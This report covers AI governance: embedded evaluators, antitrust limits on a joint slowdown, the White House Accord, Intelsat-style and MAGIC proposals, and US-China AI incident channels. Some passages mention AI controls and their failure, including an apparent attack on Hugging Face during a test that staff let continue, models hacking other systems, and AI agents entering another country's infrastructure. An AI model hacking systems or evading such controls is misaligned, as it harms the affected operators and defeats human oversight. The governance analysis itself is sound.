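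Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes this right to explain the limits of its work as an essential part of the deal. The right lets readers tell an investigation that found no problems from one that was incomplete. But an employee who wants to report a problem privately may not want OpenAI to know about the conversation, and asking for confirmation could reveal it.

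In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of organisations but concludes that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise, although the pilots may satisfy its commitments under the White House Accord. He seems to be right, judging by the published terms. METR's work at Anthropic comes much closer to employee-like access than the pilots do.

The companies also choose their own evaluators. Anthropic says that an evaluator should not own shares in the company it examines or depend on it financially. Accenture, the first embedded evaluator Anthropic named, is a very large consulting firm that hardly depends on Anthropic. But the two have run a joint business group since December 2025, and Anthropic pays for the evaluation, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter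 that nobody should assess a laboratory while doing other significant business with it.

None of this slows AI development by itself, but evaluators could help to verify a pause. METR already works inside two competing companies, which is part of what Alaga and Schuett's common auditor would do. However, there is no rule that a failed test at one company stops work at the other.

### When a joint slowdown breaks US law

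That missing rule would probably also cause the most legal trouble. Under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a plain agreement between rivals to limit output is illegal *per se*, meaning it is illegal whatever its effects. If three cement makers agree to close a factory each, they can't defend themselves by showing that prices hardly rose. Courts judge most other agreements by weighing their benefits and harms, an approach called the *rule of reason*.

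Courts are strict about agreements among competitors because companies can profit from jointly producing less. Suppose two AI developers each take in $15 billion a year, and each spends $10 billion a year on a new model just to keep up with the other. If both agree to skip a year, their customers pay the same for older models and each company saves $10 billion. The companies would gain even if the new models were perfectly safe, so a court can't assume a joint slowdown is a sacrifice for the public good.

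In 1969 the US government accused the big carmakers of using a joint programme on exhaust pollution to delay the devices that would have reduced it. The carmakers settled without admitting wrongdoing. A pact between AI developers could likewise delay a safety improvement that one of them would otherwise have used to attract customers.

Antitrust defendants have had little success arguing that their agreements served the public. The National Society of Professional Engineers prohibited its members from competing for work on price, and argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous structures. The Supreme Court rejected the argument in 1978. The Sherman Act rests on the judgment that competition produces better results, so a defendant cannot argue that competition itself is too dangerous for its industry. In 1990 the Court ruled against lawyers in Washington who had together stopped accepting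 poor defendants' cases until the city paid them more, although the lawyers argued that better pay would improve those defendants' representation.

Felstead suggests that a court might treat AI more leniently, because a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had no part in any sale. A pause that starts when a model fails a test is also narrower than the engineers' rule, which covered every job. But people inside a collapsing building usually had no part in hiring the engineer either, and the engineers still lost their case. A developer could reasonably hope to win such a case but would be unwise to count on it.

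A plaintiff who wins an antitrust suit collects three times its loss, and any member of the illegal agreement can be held liable for the full amount, with no right to make the others contribute. If customers had lost $200 million, a single developer might have to pay $600 million. State attorneys general and private plaintiffs can sue even when the federal government chooses not to. A company's lawyers may therefore advise against a pause even if they think it is probably legal.

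Section 1 applies only if there is an agreement. If OpenAI reads that Anthropic has paused and independently decides to do the same, it has probably broken no law. But as Felstead points out, the features that make a joint pause reliable also help to prove that the companies agreed to it. A written commitment sets out the terms, and notices of failed tests show that the companies communicated. Inspections and penalties resemble the methods cartels use to catch and punish members who secretly produce too much. Developers would be safer in court if they made the pause vaguer and dropped the penalties, but each would then have less reason to trust that the others had stopped.

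The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which dates from 1984, offers some help. It requires courts to judge joint research projects by the rule of reason. If the partners notify the government in time, they also owe a successful plaintiff only its actual loss, instead of three times as much. Rivals could use the act to develop safety tests together. But it generally does not protect agreements that restrict the partners' research outside the joint project, as a pause would. Holland & Knight therefore describes its protection as partial.

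### The consumers' lawsuit

Six days after Amodei's essay, four consumers filed *Buist v. Anthropic PBC* in a federal court in California, accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. They want to represent other users in a class action, and they are seeking triple damages and an order to end the alleged agreement (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*).

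In their complaint, the plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance, and they say that the companies confirmed the agreement in public. Amodei had written that some coordination would need an antitrust waiver, which the plaintiffs take as a sign that he knew the legal risk. They take Altman's statement that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption as a sign that the companies went ahead anyway. The complaint contains no leaked documents and does not claim that the safety concerns are fake.

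A 1939 Supreme Court case gives this theory some support. A cinema chain had sent eight film distributors a letter asking them to impose minimum ticket prices. Each distributor could see that the others had received the same letter, and they largely complied. The Court found that they had joined an illegal agreement, even without direct evidence that they had discussed it with each other.

The AI executives' replies were less uniform. Musk agreed with Amodei but did not expect research to slow. OpenAI's firmest commitment was to admit evaluators, which doesn't limit anyone's output. In 2007 the Supreme Court held that a complaint must contain facts that plausibly suggest an agreement, and that similar behaviour alone is not enough. The consumers will also have to show that they lost something, perhaps by estimating how much better the models would otherwise have been. Their case looks fairly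 weak on the public evidence, although documents from the companies' private talks could change that.

SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and to use arbitration. *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit* (Koenig, 2026) reported on 27 October that the plaintiffs opposed both moves. By 16 November the judge had refused to separate the company's case, according to *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026). That decision was procedural and did not address whether the companies had broken the law. The suit was still only a proposed class action.

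Several non-profits are seeking nearly the opposite in another lawsuit. On 12 November they asked a California state court to freeze the development of advanced AI by the same four companies and Meta, according to Atkins (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Suit To Halt 'Insane' AI Development*. If the non-profits won, the developers would presumably have a good defense against the consumers' antitrust claim for any later slowdown, because obeying a court order is not conspiring with rivals.

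### The dispute over an exemption

Amodei's essay asked the US government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Earlier in 2026, some senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026).

Amodei's request met strong opposition. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for an exemption and new regulations at the same time. He thinks such companies want barriers against new competitors. He was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic, according to The Indian Express's *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Two Republican senators also attacked the idea on 15 September,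 according to Mark's *Smackdown for AI companies seeking ‘antitrust exemption’* (2026). Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, objected to a few commercially aligned companies writing the rules behind a waiver.

By October the request seems to have grown. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported that AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The administration's term "moat-digging" means building barriers that keep new competitors away from an established company. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) likewise calls the request a ruse.

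Critics are right that an exemption could help the largest companies if it let them write safety standards for everyone, because they could choose standards that only a rich company could afford. This worry applies much less to a pause that binds only the leaders. If Anthropic, Google and OpenAI stopped for six months and Cohere did not, Cohere would have time to catch up. A regulator could therefore be much more relaxed about an agreement in which the leaders restrain only themselves than about one that imposes conditions on outsiders.

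Lehane and Amodei do not necessarily disagree about the law. Lehane said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not need a waiver to *talk* about safety. Amodei was also concerned with limits on the pace of development, which carry a much greater legal risk.

### How developers could cooperate lawfully

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a group of antitrust experts about this in November. Almost none wanted Congress to create a special exemption. The most common view was that ordinary law could already distinguish genuine safety cooperation from a cartel, but that guidance from the antitrust agencies would help. One expert partly disagreed, arguing that the Professional Engineers case might prevent courts from weighing safety against lost competition at all.

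Another expert warned that industries have often used safety standards to exclude competitors. In the 1980s, makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring recruited 230 people to join a fire safety association and vote against a proposal to approve plastic pipe. The proposal failed by four votes. One of the steel companies was sued, and the Supreme Court ruled that it was not immune from antitrust liability. AI developers could reduce this danger by letting smaller companies and independent experts help set their tests.

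Sharing information about dangers is probably the safest form of cooperation. The antitrust agencies have said that companies may generally exchange information about cybersecurity threats, and several experts cited this statement after Amodei's essay. The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, already arranges such exchanges. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024, and in 2025 the members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The agreement covers the notification in Alaga and Schuett's third step, but it doesn't require a member that hears about a rival's dangerous model to stop its own work.

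A common auditor could go further. Each developer would sign a separate contract, and the auditor would tell it only what it needed to know, such as that a similar model had failed a particular test. Competitors would then exchange few commercial secrets. Felstead considers this more defensible than a direct agreement, but one company's failed test would still stop another's work, so a court might treat the separate contracts as a single agreement among the developers. It would be safer for the auditor to publish its findings and let each developer decide how to respond, but the developers would then be relying largely on public pressure again.

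The agencies could also say in advance what they would allow. The Justice Department issues *business review letters*, in which it states whether it currently intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. In April 2020 it answered medical suppliers who wanted to coordinate deliveries of protective equipment within days of their request. The Justice Department and the FTC have also opened an inquiry into new guidelines on cooperation between competitors, and several respondents asked for these to cover AI safety. Such guidance would reassure companies, but it doesn't bind private plaintiffs or the states, so a favourable letter would not have prevented the four consumers from suing.

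The developers would need a law to protect them from private lawsuits. The Defense Production Act already gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they follow a voluntary agreement that the government has approved. Officials must attend the meetings, and the attorney general must find that a less anticompetitive agreement would not be enough. The government used the act this way for medical supplies during the pandemic. It is uncertain whether slowing AI development would count as serving national defence. ABC News also listed President Trump's opposition among the main obstacles to a slowdown.

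A new exemption could have similar safeguards. It might cover only pauses that follow a failed test, require the companies to publish their agreements, prohibit discussion of prices or customers, and expire after two years unless Congress renewed it. Such a narrow exemption would be harder to abuse than a general permission to coordinate, but it would not protect the companies from competition authorities in other countries.

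A legal duty to pause would avoid most of these problems, because a company that obeys a law is not making an agreement with its rivals. The law would also bind developers that did not want to join, and executives would not have to justify a voluntary loss of revenue to their shareholders. But Congress would have to define dangerous capabilities, decide who measures them, and create a way to update the thresholds as models changed. In June, Felstead saw no sign that such a law was imminent.

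## Arrangements that bind governments and AI firms together

By December 2026 no federal law required American developers to pause, but six companies had made some written safety promises. Their leaders and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. According to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), the companies' signatories were OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI.

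### The White House Accord

The accord fills one page, not counting the signatures. Under it, each company sets up four layers of control over its most advanced models:

1. Internal controls monitor what the models can do during training and use, especially with cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. They should also keep the models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
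3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks the same things independently.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

Only the first two layers are likely to work fast enough to stop an attack like the one on Hugging Face. OpenAI's on-call staff saw an alert in June and let the test continue. An internal team with the power to overrule them might have stopped the test, but an auditor or a board committee would probably have heard about it much later. None of the four layers requires a company to stop work when a model reaches a particular test result.

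Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that it contains no penalties and assigns no federal agency to supervise the companies. The accord also does not specify who the auditors are or what they must test. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it sets no common auditor or testing method. Six companies could therefore hire six auditors who each examine different things, and nobody could compare the results. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

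A company that ignored its promises could still face legal action. The Federal Trade Commission has often treated broken public promises, such as those in privacy policies, as consumer deception. But the agency would have to choose to bring such a case, and the accord's vague wording would make the case difficult.

The companies agreed on dates only at the meeting of 3 December. CNA quotes the White House's list:

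| Date | What the companies should have done |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Formed the internal team, hired the external auditor and announced a process for putting the internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopted minimum internal standards for the controls, and held a board committee meeting to review compliance |

The companies say only that they "will aim" to hold the board meeting on time, a weaker promise than the others. Outsiders can easily check whether a company has hired an auditor, but they will find it much harder to judge the minimum standards, which the companies may be able to set as low as they like. The first deadline also required little of Anthropic and OpenAI, because both had let in outside evaluators by mid-November.

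The accord creates very little joint responsibility among the six companies. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes its principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". The companies' only common task is to meet regularly and work out standards and best practices. If Meta missed a deadline, Google would have no claim against it. If an auditor found a dangerous flaw in one company's model, the other five would not have to look for the same flaw in theirs. One advantage is that companies that promise nothing to their rivals run less risk under antitrust law.

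Nvidia, a member of the group, could punish a breach by refusing to sell chips to the violator, but the four layers concern models, and Nvidia promised nothing about its sales. An agreement among the six to cut off a rival would also raise antitrust problems. The government could have gained some influence by offering the companies something in return, such as faster permits for data centres, and withdrawing it from any company that broke its word. But only the companies made commitments in the accord. The signatories accepted that it "may make sense" to turn the four layers into law eventually.

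### How Intelsat combined states and companies

Intelsat, which ran the first global system of communications satellites, bound governments and companies together much more tightly. The research organisation Forethought describes Intelsat's early years in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025).

In 1962, Congress created a private company, COMSAT, to build a satellite communications system with other countries, although the United States could have built one alone. The US government wanted a quick success against the Soviet Union in space, and it wanted the satellites to serve developing countries. AT&T, which dominated American telephone service, was planning a system that would mainly have connected rich countries.

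In 1964 the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a number of European countries signed interim agreements on communications satellites. They based votes on each country's expected use of the satellites, estimated from its international telephone traffic. The United States got about 60% of the votes, and its share could not fall below 50.5%, however many countries joined.

For fourteen kinds of important decision, the Americans also needed the support of members with another 12.5% of the votes. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so the Americans needed at least one European member. If the members disagreed for 60 days about certain matters, such as a budget or a launch, the Americans then needed only another 8.5%. On those matters Europe could delay the Americans but could not stop them if Canada, Japan and Australia agreed with them. In practice the members made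 most decisions unanimously. The Europeans may have been satisfied, or they may have seen no point in forcing a vote they would lose.

The European governments accepted American control partly because it was temporary. Everyone expected the American lead in technology to shrink, and the interim agreements committed the members to negotiate permanent terms later. Those talks began in 1969, and the new terms took effect in 1973.

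The permanent treaty, which the United Nations publishes as *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization* (1971), came with a second agreement about operations and money. Each government signed the treaty, then either signed the operating agreement itself or chose a public or private telecommunications body to sign it. Most chose their state telephone company, while the United States chose COMSAT. These signatories provided the capital and owned Intelsat in proportion to their use of it, so a signatory with 5% of the traffic put up 5% of the money and owned 5% of the satellites.

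The treaty gave each government one vote in an assembly that dealt with general policy. A board of about twenty governors ran the business. Their votes were based on investment, and no governor could cast more than 40% of the total. The board had to try for unanimity first. If it failed, a proposal could pass with the support of either at least four governors who together held two-thirds of the votes, or all but three governors, however many votes they held.

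With 40% of the votes on a board of twenty, the United States needed at least three other governors to pass or block a decision. It needed them to block one because seventeen governors could overrule the rest. In 1964, it had been able to block any decision alone.

Intelsat achieved global coverage in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing, and a Soviet rival founded in 1971 stayed small. Intelsat ran into trouble once private competitors and fibre-optic cables arrived in the 1980s. In *Telecommunications* (2004), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) reports that competitors objected to Intelsat's immunity from lawsuits and frequent exemption from tax. Intelsat's own decision-makers also thought that decisions among governments took too long. In July 2001 Intelsat transferred its satellites to a private company.

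A small intergovernmental body, ITSO, remained to make sure Intelsat kept serving countries that depended on it. The satellite operator SES has since bought Intelsat, and ITSO now oversees SES (ITSO, 2026). A working document from June shows that ITSO was still looking for ways to make SES provide ITSO's minimum funding (ITSO, 2026). A supervisor is in a weak position when it has to get its money from the company it supervises.

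Intelsat is good evidence that governments and companies can own and run an important technology together, but much weaker evidence that they can restrain a dangerous one. A country that launched its own satellites took some business from Intelsat but put nobody in danger. Under the 1971 treaty, members could only make recommendations about such plans, whereas an AI project meant to end a race would have to stop its rivals.

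### Three proposals for developing AI together

Several researchers want governments to jointly develop the most advanced AI, by which they mostly mean *artificial general intelligence* (AGI). Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. Forethought suggests an "Intelsat for AGI", though it calls the plan work in progress and expects to be wrong about many of the details.

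In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose a single institution with the exclusive right to develop advanced AI. *Taking control* (2023) contains another version of this plan.

The third proposal is a "CERN for AI", named after the physics laboratory near Geneva that twelve European countries founded in 1954. People use this name for very different things. The Simon Institute counted 14 proposals and three existing projects with that label, according to *A CERN for AI is a distraction*. They include an institute for testing models, a source of computing power for Europe and a joint project to build frontier models. The table describes the European laboratory proposed in CFG's *Building CERN for AI*, except where it notes that it describes CERN's own practice.

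| | Intelsat for AGI | MAGIC | CERN for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Nine founders: the US, the UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Others can join later. | Any country, perhaps starting with the US, China and a few supporters | European countries and some founders from outside the EU |
| Decisions | Votes by ownership, with 52% for the US | World leaders and AI experts decide what is safe to develop | One vote per country, if it followed CERN |
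| Who holds the models | Each founder holds an encrypted part | A guarded site cut off from the internet | Presumably the laboratory |
| Outsiders | Access to models, trade and some ownership, if they stop training frontier models | No advanced chips | Published research, if it followed CERN |
| Private laboratories | One or more work for the project, and the rest need permission for the largest training runs | They can develop only less advanced AI | They continue as before |

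Under Forethought's proposal, the eight smaller founders would share 15% of the ownership. Another 10% would go to countries that follow the rules, and later members and companies could buy the remaining 23%. The United States could make ordinary decisions alone, but major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or which company to hire, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders.

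The two-thirds requirement may protect the other founders less than it appears to. Companies could own shares but not vote, so if they bought the whole 23%, voting shares would make up at most 77% of the total. The United States would have 52 of those 77, or about 68%, and would pass the two-thirds mark by itself. The treaty could prevent this by fixing the American vote at 52%. Otherwise, only the need for six founders would restrain the United States, and Forethought left that condition out of the draft treaty in its appendix.

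Under the same plan, the project would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times as large as companies would otherwise attempt. Other developers in member countries would need the project's approval for any run above $10^{27}$ operations. Countries outside the project that also respected this limit would share the 10%, half of it divided equally and half by population, so a country with a sixth of their combined population would own slightly less than 1%. Members would also promise not to use AI to violate these countries' sovereignty. Countries that ignored the limit would lose all trade related to AI.

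MAGIC would be much stricter. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest banning all outside training runs above $10^{24}$ operations, the same limit as in the draft by Scher and colleagues. Cloud computing companies would have to refuse larger jobs. MAGIC's own researchers would begin with models about as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and try to build equally capable ones that they could prove safe. They would move on to stronger models only if they succeeded. Members would share the benefits, such as new medicines. Hausenloy and colleagues do not address whether governments could be persuaded to accept such a ban.

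A European CERN for AI would not restrict anyone else. *CERN for AI*, by the International Center for Future Generations, puts the budget at €30–35 billion over three years, to give the laboratory competitive computing power and let it try several approaches to trustworthy AI. The European Commission has launched its own initiatives. In *The European Commission is playing with words*, Hoos and Irgens say these fall far short of what is needed. Both are directors of CAIRNE, a European confederation of AI laboratories.

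*A CERN for AI is a distraction* makes the stronger objection that, without a pause elsewhere, the new laboratory's models would be two or three generations behind. It could still do useful safety research, but it would have little control over the risk from the leading developers. It also could not publish its results, as CERN does, if they included a method for building dangerous models.

### Who would control the project

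A project that builds the world's most capable AI could give enormous power to whoever controls it. Concentrated power is one of Forethought's main worries about an international project, and it accepts that well-regulated private companies would spread power more widely. But it prefers an international project to an American one because each member would fear domination by the others and insist on safeguards.

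Its main technical safeguard is to encrypt the finished model and give each of the nine founders a part, so that nobody could open it unless six of them agreed. This should protect a stored model very well. If a thief had an independent 10% chance of stealing each part, the chance of getting at least six would be less than one in 15,000. But a data centre that runs the model will normally need a usable copy, which a thief or the host government could try to take instead.

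All nine founders would also have access to switches that shut down the project's data centres. If any founder could use them alone, each would have a right to stop the project. This would help against an American attempt to take over the project, but half of the computing power would be in the United States, and an American government planning a takeover would probably disable the switches first. The smaller founders would be better protected if they kept control of something the United States still needed, such as the Dutch machines for making chips.

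*Taking control* presents MAGIC as a way to get democratic oversight of work that companies now race each other to do. MAGIC might avoid control by one great power if it included both the United States and China, and Hausenloy and colleagues suggest putting it somewhere neutral, such as Singapore. However, Singapore could not defend the site against a great power that wanted to seize it. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends planning for attempts by insiders to seize power. It also recommends a team to estimate the risk of catastrophe at each stage, separate from the people who manage that risk.

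Legitimacy is a related problem. Forethought admits that the nine founding members it proposes would be unrepresentative and that this would be unjust to most of the world's population. But it argues that a small group may be the only feasible alternative to one country deciding everything. Although Taiwan is important in chipmaking, Forethought left it out of the founding group to make China more likely to join.

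### Capture by the companies

Governments would depend on companies to do the work, and the companies would know far more about it than the officials supervising them. Intelsat had a mild form of this problem. COMSAT managed Intelsat's satellite system while also representing the United States, the system's largest investor, and six of COMSAT's fifteen directors came from telecommunications carriers. The other members took management away from COMSAT under Intelsat's permanent agreements, but the handover was not complete until 1979.

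Forethought's plan offers some protection against this. Companies would have no votes, the project would own the models, and choosing the contractor would be a major decision. Intelsat made companies compete for contracts to build its equipment. Competition would be harder to maintain in AI, because a company that had built three generations of models for the project might be the only one able to build the fourth. It could then demand better terms or resist inspections. Hiring two companies from the start would help, though it would cost more and give thieves another target.

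The same problem could arise sooner under the White House Accord. The signatories help write the standards, choose their own auditors and report to their own boards. The best argument for relying on auditors anyway, made in National Law Review, is that regulators lack the companies' technical knowledge and detailed rules could quickly go out of date. That is a good reason for flexible standards, but someone other than the companies could still choose the auditors.

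### Slowness and a single point of failure

A project run by several governments may also be too slow. Congress created COMSAT two years before the members signed Intelsat's interim agreements, and the permanent terms took another four years to negotiate and bring into force. AI developers release new models every few months. Forethought accepts that bureaucracy could cause the project to fall behind its competitors or make dangerous mistakes.

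The plan lets other countries decide only a few important questions and leaves daily management to the United States. In its introduction to the plan, Forethought argues that this would preserve most of the benefits of an international project. It would be faster, but it would weaken the protection against American domination, because a series of ordinary decisions about staff, security and research could settle a major question before the other founders voted on it.

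MAGIC's defenders argue that if nobody else may train advanced models, the project has no competitors to fall behind and can take its time. This depends on everyone obeying the ban. If a secret project elsewhere broke it, MAGIC's caution would become a disadvantage, and its researchers might not find out until they had lost their lead.

Putting all the work in one project also means that one mistake could be enough to cause a disaster. But separate developers each add their own risk of disaster, so a single project would be safer if its risk were lower than their combined risk. A careful project with no rivals might manage this easily. However, Forethought's version would train much larger models than companies otherwise would, which could make each model more dangerous. Forethought replies that a bigger lead would give the project time to slow down or stop at the most dangerous points.

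Hausenloy and colleagues accept that several research groups trying different approaches would probably make faster progress on safety than one central laboratory. They suggest that MAGIC could instead be a network of fewer than ten laboratories, each with its own scientific direction. If one group's method failed, another's might work, but each additional laboratory would add another place a dangerous model could leak from.

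## Agreements on AI between rival states

In 2026 the United States and China promised to warn each other of AI accidents and to keep talking, but they have not agreed to anything like a joint laboratory.

### What Washington and Beijing have announced

US and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva channel ended with the change of US administration, mainly because of who had staffed it, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

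In May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing that their governments would hold talks on AI, as a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson confirmed on gov.cn. In *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, Chen (2026) reported that the talks planned for September would be the first devoted only to AI since Trump returned to office. On 20 September, after meeting the Chinese vice premier in New York, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. China's state news agency said only that the two men had discussed issues "relating to AI" (Sedensky, *Bessent*, 2026).

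Both governments announced the channel after the presidents met in Washington later that week. The American wording in the first two rows below comes from a White House fact sheet, which Berkowitz (2026) quotes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The Chinese wording comes from Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026). The last two rows cover the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November.

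| Subject | American wording | Chinese wording | Status in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "communication channel for AI-related incidents" | Agreed, but not yet working in mid-November |
| Dialogue | Talks on "risks and benefits related to SI" | "dialogue on AI, with next round set for November" | The presidents discussed AI but issued no joint text on it |
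| Guardrails | Trump said that having them was good | Xi said the two should "ensure that AI is always under human control" | Undefined |
| Military AI | Bessent said humans should "always be involved" in military decisions | No written statement | No published rules or monitoring |

The September announcements match closely, so both governments have accepted the same two tasks, at least publicly. But Berkowitz points out that neither has said which incidents would count, or what each would tell the other.

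Bessent had higher hopes for the Shenzhen meeting, saying on 10 November that the two sides expected to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The outcome was vaguer. Trump told NBC that the two leaders had agreed on "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to the news aggregator BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). In Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), Trump says only that they agreed guardrails were good.

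In the Chinese account carried by Global Times (2026), Xi calls for better communication and coordination on AI's safety risks, but the phrase "minimum guardrails" does not appear. The White House had not released its own account when CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* appeared a few days later. The "agreement" therefore seems to rest on what Trump said in interviews. On the day of the meeting, he told other leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. He may have meant that each country should write its own rules, in which case neither would have any obligation to the other.

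The military understanding has a similar weakness. No written statement from the talks includes it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Lima understanding was narrower, but both governments put it in their official accounts. Bessent also described the new understanding in two ways. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. A drone that picks its own target would break the first rule but might not break the second.

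Even with a clear rule, it would be hard to check whether a human had really made the decision. An officer with ten seconds to approve a computer's recommendation is involved in the decision but may have no time to question it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on such recommendations unless the limits were clear. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that by 28 November neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

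### Chip controls in the same week

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries. It took effect on the day the presidents met. Exporters now need a licence to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, though companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt. CNA reported that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. The day before the rule was issued, the State Department had announced that Singapore had signed the San Francisco Declaration on protecting AI supply chains.

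Bessent saw no conflict between the rule and the talks. He told CNBC that American laboratories had to stay ahead because their lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Cui Fan, a Chinese economist, took a less favourable view of the American approach in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), saying that Washington wants to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage.

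Both descriptions are probably accurate. In Nash's terms, the controls worsen China's fallback, which could help the United States get a better deal in a later negotiation. But the United States has not used them that way. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that it kept chip controls out of the September talks. China therefore could not have obtained more chips in return for accepting limits on AI. The controls also give China a stronger reason to make its own chips, which Trump expects it to do if the United States refuses to sell.

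An accident channel can still be useful despite the controls, because rivals can share an interest in avoiding accidental conflict. Supporters of the talks in both countries make this argument. In a discussion published by Brookings (2026), Edelman said the talks rest on mutual interest, not mutual trust. Teng, a Chinese speaker quoted in China Daily, pointed out that Washington and Moscow worked together to reduce nuclear risks while competing fiercely.

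### The hotline and the rules at sea

The best-known product of that Cold War cooperation is the hotline. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American officials needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode a long message from Khrushchev. The two governments agreed on a direct line in June 1963, and it was working ten weeks later. It carried typed text instead of speech, which left time for translation and for the leaders to think.

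President Johnson used the hotline in June 1967, when Israel was at war with its Arab neighbours and the American and Soviet fleets were both in the eastern Mediterranean. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, Johnson told the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that American aircraft were flying towards it only to help. Without the message, Soviet commanders might have thought the planes were joining the war. Two days later Kosygin used the hotline to threaten military action if Israel did not stop its advance, and Johnson moved his fleet closer to Syria. The hotline helped each leader understand what the other was doing, whether or not the news was reassuring.

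The hotline agreement did not specify when the two sides had to use the hotline. In a second agreement in 1971, each country promised to tell the other immediately about any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon. The AI channel still needs a similar definition of which incidents to report. It could cover, for example, any case in which AI agents from one country get into the other's power, water or military systems.

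The 1972 agreement on incidents at sea dealt with conduct that was much more common. American and Soviet warships used to follow each other closely and stage mock attacks. In May 1967 an American destroyer collided with Soviet ships on two successive days in the Sea of Japan. The agreement required captains to stay far enough away to avoid a collision, signal their intentions, and stop aiming guns or missile launchers at each other's ships. Officers from the two navies met every year to review complaints.

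American officials reported far fewer serious incidents afterwards. It helped that a captain could see the other ship break a rule and respond in kind, and that a collision would hurt both sides. The negotiators had also left out what they could not settle, including a fixed minimum distance and the movements of submerged submarines. Still, in 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea, in waters the Soviet Union claimed. Neither agreement slowed the arms race, and the Soviet Union went on adding nuclear warheads for two decades after it got the hotline.

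China and the United States have had a Military Maritime Consultative Agreement since 1998, which provides for regular talks about safety at sea. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend a standing AI dialogue that draws on this experience. They argue that such talks last if the meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides see some value in them.

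Communication channels between the United States and China have been unreliable during disputes. In 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane, and American officials complained that their Chinese counterparts did not take their calls for hours. In 2022 China suspended maritime talks with the United States because the Speaker of the US House of Representatives had visited Taiwan, and the talks did not resume until 2024. China seems to value these channels partly because it can withdraw them. A channel for AI would be more reliable if both governments agreed to keep it open during disputes about other subjects and tested it every day, as the operators of the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow did.

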